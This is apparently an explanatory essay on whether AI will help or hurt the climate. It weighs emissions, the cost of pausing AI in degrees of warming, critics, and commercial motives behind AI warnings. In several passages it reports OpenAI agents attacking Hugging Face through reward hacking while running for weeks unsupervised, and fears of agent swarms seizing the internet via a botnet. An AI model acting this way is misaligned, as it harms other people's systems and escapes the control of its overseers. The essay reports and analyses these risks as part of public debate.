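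The comparison is little help in judging AI's effect on the climate. People eat whether or not AI exists, so the electricity AI uses comes on top of their food. The comparison might be a reasonable way to think about efficiency, because one trained model can serve millions of people, but efficiency per task is a poor guide to total emissions. The IEA found that the energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen by at least 90 per cent a year, yet total consumption has risen sharply because people use AI more and for tasks that need more energy, such as making videos.

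Google, which was aiming for net zero by 2030, disclosed in July 2024 that its emissions had risen by 48 per cent since 2019, largely because of its data centres.

### Can AI get anything built?

In a 2024 response to Altman's essay, James Temple, who writes about energy for MIT Technology Review, argued that climate change is a problem of infrastructure and that better ideas cannot remove the main obstacles. Companies will not willingly scrap a profitable steelworks or power station. Replacing such plants fast enough requires strict policies, and every new law or wind farm meets opposition from people who would pay for it or live within sight of it. Temple accepted that cheaper technology makes these choices easier, but denied that AI can settle the political conflicts.

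The best reply is that cheap technology has already changed what governments and companies choose to do. Solar generation has grown more than tenfold since 2015, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). In 2025 electricity generation from fossil fuels fell in both China and India, the first time this century that it had fallen in both in the same year. Nobody had to persuade either country to put the climate before growth. Slower growth in demand helped, but so did record additions of clean power, which in China were mostly solar. If AI did for batteries, steel or fusion what mass production did for solar power, many of the political fights that Temple describes would become easier to win.

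This reply supports Hassabis's faith in technology more than his despair about collective action. Solar panels became cheap partly because governments in Germany, China and elsewhere subsidised them for years while they were expensive. An invention from an AI laboratory would probably need similar help to get from a prototype to a cheap product, so the world would still have to act even with better technology.

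Temple's point is strongest for equipment that is already cheap. The IEA counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a grid connection, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. It thinks better technology and more flexible contracts could free enough capacity for 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of them. Software can help, for example by calculating how much power a line can safely carry in the day's weather. But regulators would have to change their rules before grid operators could make full use of it, and the remaining projects would still need new lines across people's land.

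## Can the same people warn of catastrophe and promise a climate rescue?

Altman and Hassabis expect AI to help fix the climate, but they also signed the statement that it might cause human extinction. A critic could say they cannot mean both. If AI could kill everyone, nobody should build it to cut emissions, and if it is safe enough to rely on for the climate, the warnings look exaggerated.

The usual answer is that AI will bring the benefits if it stays under human control and disaster if it escapes control or falls into the wrong hands. The two claims don't contradict each other, because they describe different futures. An AI would have to be extremely good at science to invent a cheap fusion plant, and the same ability would make it dangerous in the hands of someone planning a pandemic.

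Amodei (2026) thinks the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

This answer works only if people who take extinction seriously make their promise of a climate fix conditional on AI staying under control. Altman left out that condition in his 2024 essay. Even a controlled AI would face the political obstacles that Temple described.

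The two conditional claims can both be true, but they don't settle how fast to build AI. Suppose one person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of losing control of AI and that waiting would not lower it, while another thinks the chance is 20 per cent and that two more years of safety research would halve it. Both can accept the two claims, but the first would build quickly and the second would wait.

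### Altman's answer in Tel Aviv

On 5 June 2023, six days after the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, Altman and Sutskever spoke at Tel Aviv University. Dror Globerman, an Israeli broadcaster, asked them why they were developing AI if they truly believed it endangered humankind. "That's a super fair question," Altman replied, according to Israel National News. He thought that people in the future would find life without AI barbaric, and that there was a "moral duty" to work out how to give everyone something better. He also called AI "unstoppable", so the task was to manage the risk, which he said was a large part of why OpenAI existed.

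The hardships he meant were poverty, disease and poor education, according to the longer quotation in All Israel News' *OpenAI CEO tells Israelis the pursuit of digital superintelligence*. Elsewhere in the event, Altman said that for a superintelligence, "addressing climate change would not be difficult", as Gan-El reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist*. According to the Israeli science site Hayadan, one of the two men then suggested asking the AI how to produce cheap clean energy, how to capture carbon efficiently, and how to build a plant that does this on a planetary scale.

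Altman's two reasons are hard to reconcile. If nobody can stop AI, whether to build it is no longer a choice, so a moral duty can only apply to how it is built. OpenAI also did much to make AI hard to stop by releasing ChatGPT and setting off a race among its rivals. Two years later, when the podcaster Theo Von asked him about slowing down, Altman again described an intense race, as Fortune (2025) reported.

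In September 2026, however, Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", in a post that Reece quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (2026). This did not strictly contradict what he had said in Tel Aviv, because slowing down is different from stopping. But if the leading companies can choose their speed together, "unstoppable" is a much weaker excuse than it seemed in 2023.

### Hassabis and the need for cooperation

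Hassabis looks to AI to make up for countries' failure to cooperate on climate change, but making AI safe requires the same countries to cooperate, probably in less time. In April 2025 he doubted that people would act together quickly enough on the climate, so technology would have to solve the problem. Two months earlier he had argued that rules for AI would work only if most nations agreed to them. If his pessimism about the climate is justified, he should also worry that countries will fail to make AI safe.

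Even with a safe superintelligence, countries might still have to cooperate on climate change. Solar farms can sell their electricity, but facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air make very little that anyone wants to buy, so governments would have to agree on who pays for removal on a planetary scale.

Amodei has similar doubts about politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

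Hassabis could avoid this problem if cooperating on AI were easier than cooperating on climate change, and in some ways it is. Few companies would have to agree. A few governments could also limit who trains the largest models, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips.

Fear might also help, because a company that lost control of a superintelligence would be among the victims, whereas a country that burns coal passes most of the damage on to others. If every company believed this, each would rather hold back as long as its rivals did, and they would mainly need a way to check on one another. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed one such arrangement, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails.

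Events in September 2026 gave this view some support. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably within days of Amodei's call to slow down, as Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). But a favourable response is easy to give, and there are reasons to doubt that much would follow.

Fear of disaster can slow AI development only if the companies share it. A company that puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand will keep racing, and the most confident developer can set the pace for everyone else. A worried company may also race if it expects a more reckless rival to get there first. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI before democracies do.

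The United States already uses its influence over chips to hold China back. Amodei wants Washington to keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety, so the United States would be using chips both to compete with China and to end their rivalry.

The small number of AI companies also has a drawback, because an agreement may achieve nothing if nine out of ten hold back and the tenth builds the dangerous system. With climate change, the world gets most of the benefit even if a tenth of countries don't cut their emissions. Governments have made some progress on AI. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline falls far short of the binding international rules that Hassabis thought necessary.

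### What a delay would cost the climate

If AI is going to rescue the climate, slowing it down has a cost. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. Suppose that delaying AI by a year means permanently losing one year of the emissions savings it would have brought. If those savings are 5 billion tonnes, near the top of the range that Stern and colleagues calculated for 2035, the extra warming is:

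5 × 0.45°C ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.002°C

In the most extreme case, AI would have ended all of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, about 40 billion tonnes a year:

40 × 0.45°C ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.02°C

These figures are only illustrative. The IPCC's likely range is 0.27 to 0.63°C, so the extreme case could be about 0.01 to 0.025°C. The first calculation treats all the savings as carbon dioxide, though some would be methane. Both calculations ignore tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and assume that delaying AI by a year delays the savings by exactly a year. Even 0.02°C could cause real suffering, since it would affect billions of people for centuries. Longer delays would add more warming, reaching 0.18°C for a ten-year delay in the extreme case.

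Amodei (2026) asked for a delay much shorter than ten years, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to make their models safer. On the best estimate, a two-year delay would add at most about 0.04°C of warming.

He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to have enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to have enough time to confirm it, but he did not want to halt training.

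Delaying AI might even help the climate if it made AI safer. Suppose that AI under human control would end emissions 50 years sooner than people could alone, and that losing control would forfeit the whole benefit. A one-year delay would then lose about a fiftieth of the benefit. On climate grounds alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of keeping control from 90 per cent to about 92 per cent, but nobody knows whether it would.

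Amodei thinks whether a pause makes sense depends on what researchers can do with the time. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that period to learn about later dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 behave in ways worth studying. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

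Amodei opens both essays by listing benefits of AI, and neither list mentions climate change. In September he listed curing most major diseases, faster economic growth, abundance, and a revival of democracy and freedom. In November he listed medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of life. He had made the climate promise earlier, predicting in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would improve clean energy and carbon removal.

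Disease is a better argument for developing AI quickly than climate change is. Amodei's father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People who die during a delay gain nothing from a later cure, but a climate rescue that arrives a year late still does nearly all of its good.

### Critics who think the danger is negligible

Six philosophers and computer scientists reject both the warning and the promise in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026). They argue that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe should be "minuscule", because the danger depends on AGI arriving soon and nobody knows how to build it. They add that progress could stall for lack of chips, data or an idea that cognitive science has yet to discover. They see no reason to think that machines would work out how to build something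 more intelligent than people when people cannot.

They thought the race to build AGI was the real threat, because it could hasten catastrophic climate change. They expected AI's energy demand to reach 3 per cent of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase. Even if AGI could solve the climate crisis, they doubted anyone would build it in time.

People who doubt both the catastrophe and the climate rescue are consistent, since an AI too weak to endanger humanity is probably too weak to rescue the climate. But they move too quickly from saying that nobody knows how to build AGI to saying that it almost certainly won't be built. If the route to AGI is unknown, forecasts should allow for a wide range of outcomes, and a chance close to zero is too confident for that.

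AI's progress in 2026 makes that confidence harder to defend. AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies, and by the time the article appeared on 4 November, models had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for years. People can evidently build machines that discover things their makers don't know. Running a research programme takes more than proving theorems, and shortages of chips or slow experiments could still hold AI back. These limits are a good reason to doubt any particular date for AGI, but they don't justify dismissing the danger.

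Hattiangadi and colleagues also objected to the claim that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" at Hugging Face. They called the attack reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way the designers did not intend, and pointed out that even a robot vacuum cleaner can do it. They blamed OpenAI, which had trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks without adequate supervision.

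OpenAI deserves the blame, but the incident is still worrying because a program can break into someone's computers without human-like intentions, and a more capable one with the same fault could do more damage. The account also fits Amodei's view that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI.

Their claim about energy looks weak when judged by the amount of warming, the same measure by which a delay seems to do little harm. Even if coal powered all the growth in data centres between 2025 and 2030, the extra 515 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would add only about 0.0002°C of warming for each year the emissions continued. That is worth avoiding, but it is a greater threat than AI itself only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is minuscule.

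### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Alex Steffen, a futurist who writes about climate change, thinks the AI and climate crises are alike in many ways, including political attempts to deny the risks. But he wrote in *Is AI digital coal?* (2026) that an important difference is that some people in AI seem to gain from describing the worst case, because it makes what they own or know look more valuable. He asked readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps.

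The media scholar Dave Karpf believed that Amodei's concern about AI risk was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argued that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

Karpf argued that the independent evaluators Amodei wanted to place inside AI companies would depend on the industry if it paid them well, and would soon apply for jobs there if it paid them badly. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replied that those supervisors matter because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He thought Amodei's version was closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

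A motive to exaggerate does not show that a warning is false, but it is a good reason not to let the person giving the warning design the rules alone. In November, Amodei answered part of the criticism by proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Anthropic could not withdraw from such a law the way it could from a promise. The company still went public that autumn. Kennedy (2026) remarked in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that its new investors could not say Amodei had failed to warn them.

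The climate promises deserve the same suspicion, and they are probably more useful to the companies than the warnings are. They help to justify new data centres without committing anyone to a date, while warnings can frighten customers and invite regulation. Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026) criticises the industry for relying on what AI will supposedly do rather than what it can do now.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, is hard to accuse of promoting a company, because he left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. That May he said in an interview that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, as Inquirer Technology reported in *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’* (2023). He called climate change a huge risk too, but said its remedy was clear ("you just stop burning carbon"), while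 for AI it was "not at all clear what you should do".

Hinton was comparing the urgency of the two dangers, not their size. His reason is a good argument for spending more on AI safety research, but it makes climate change sound too easy to solve, because countries have known the remedy for decades and still have not applied it.

In 2023 Hinton held much the same combination of views as the lab leaders. He thought a pause was "utterly unrealistic" and wanted development to continue because the possible benefits were so great, but with comparable resources going into safety (Daniel, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, 2023). He has since grown gloomier. In September 2026, after a briefing for American senators, he warned that AI might develop goals of its own that led it to want to get rid of people (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026).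 By November he thought it possible that "we would have been better off never developing it" (TechRadar, *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*).
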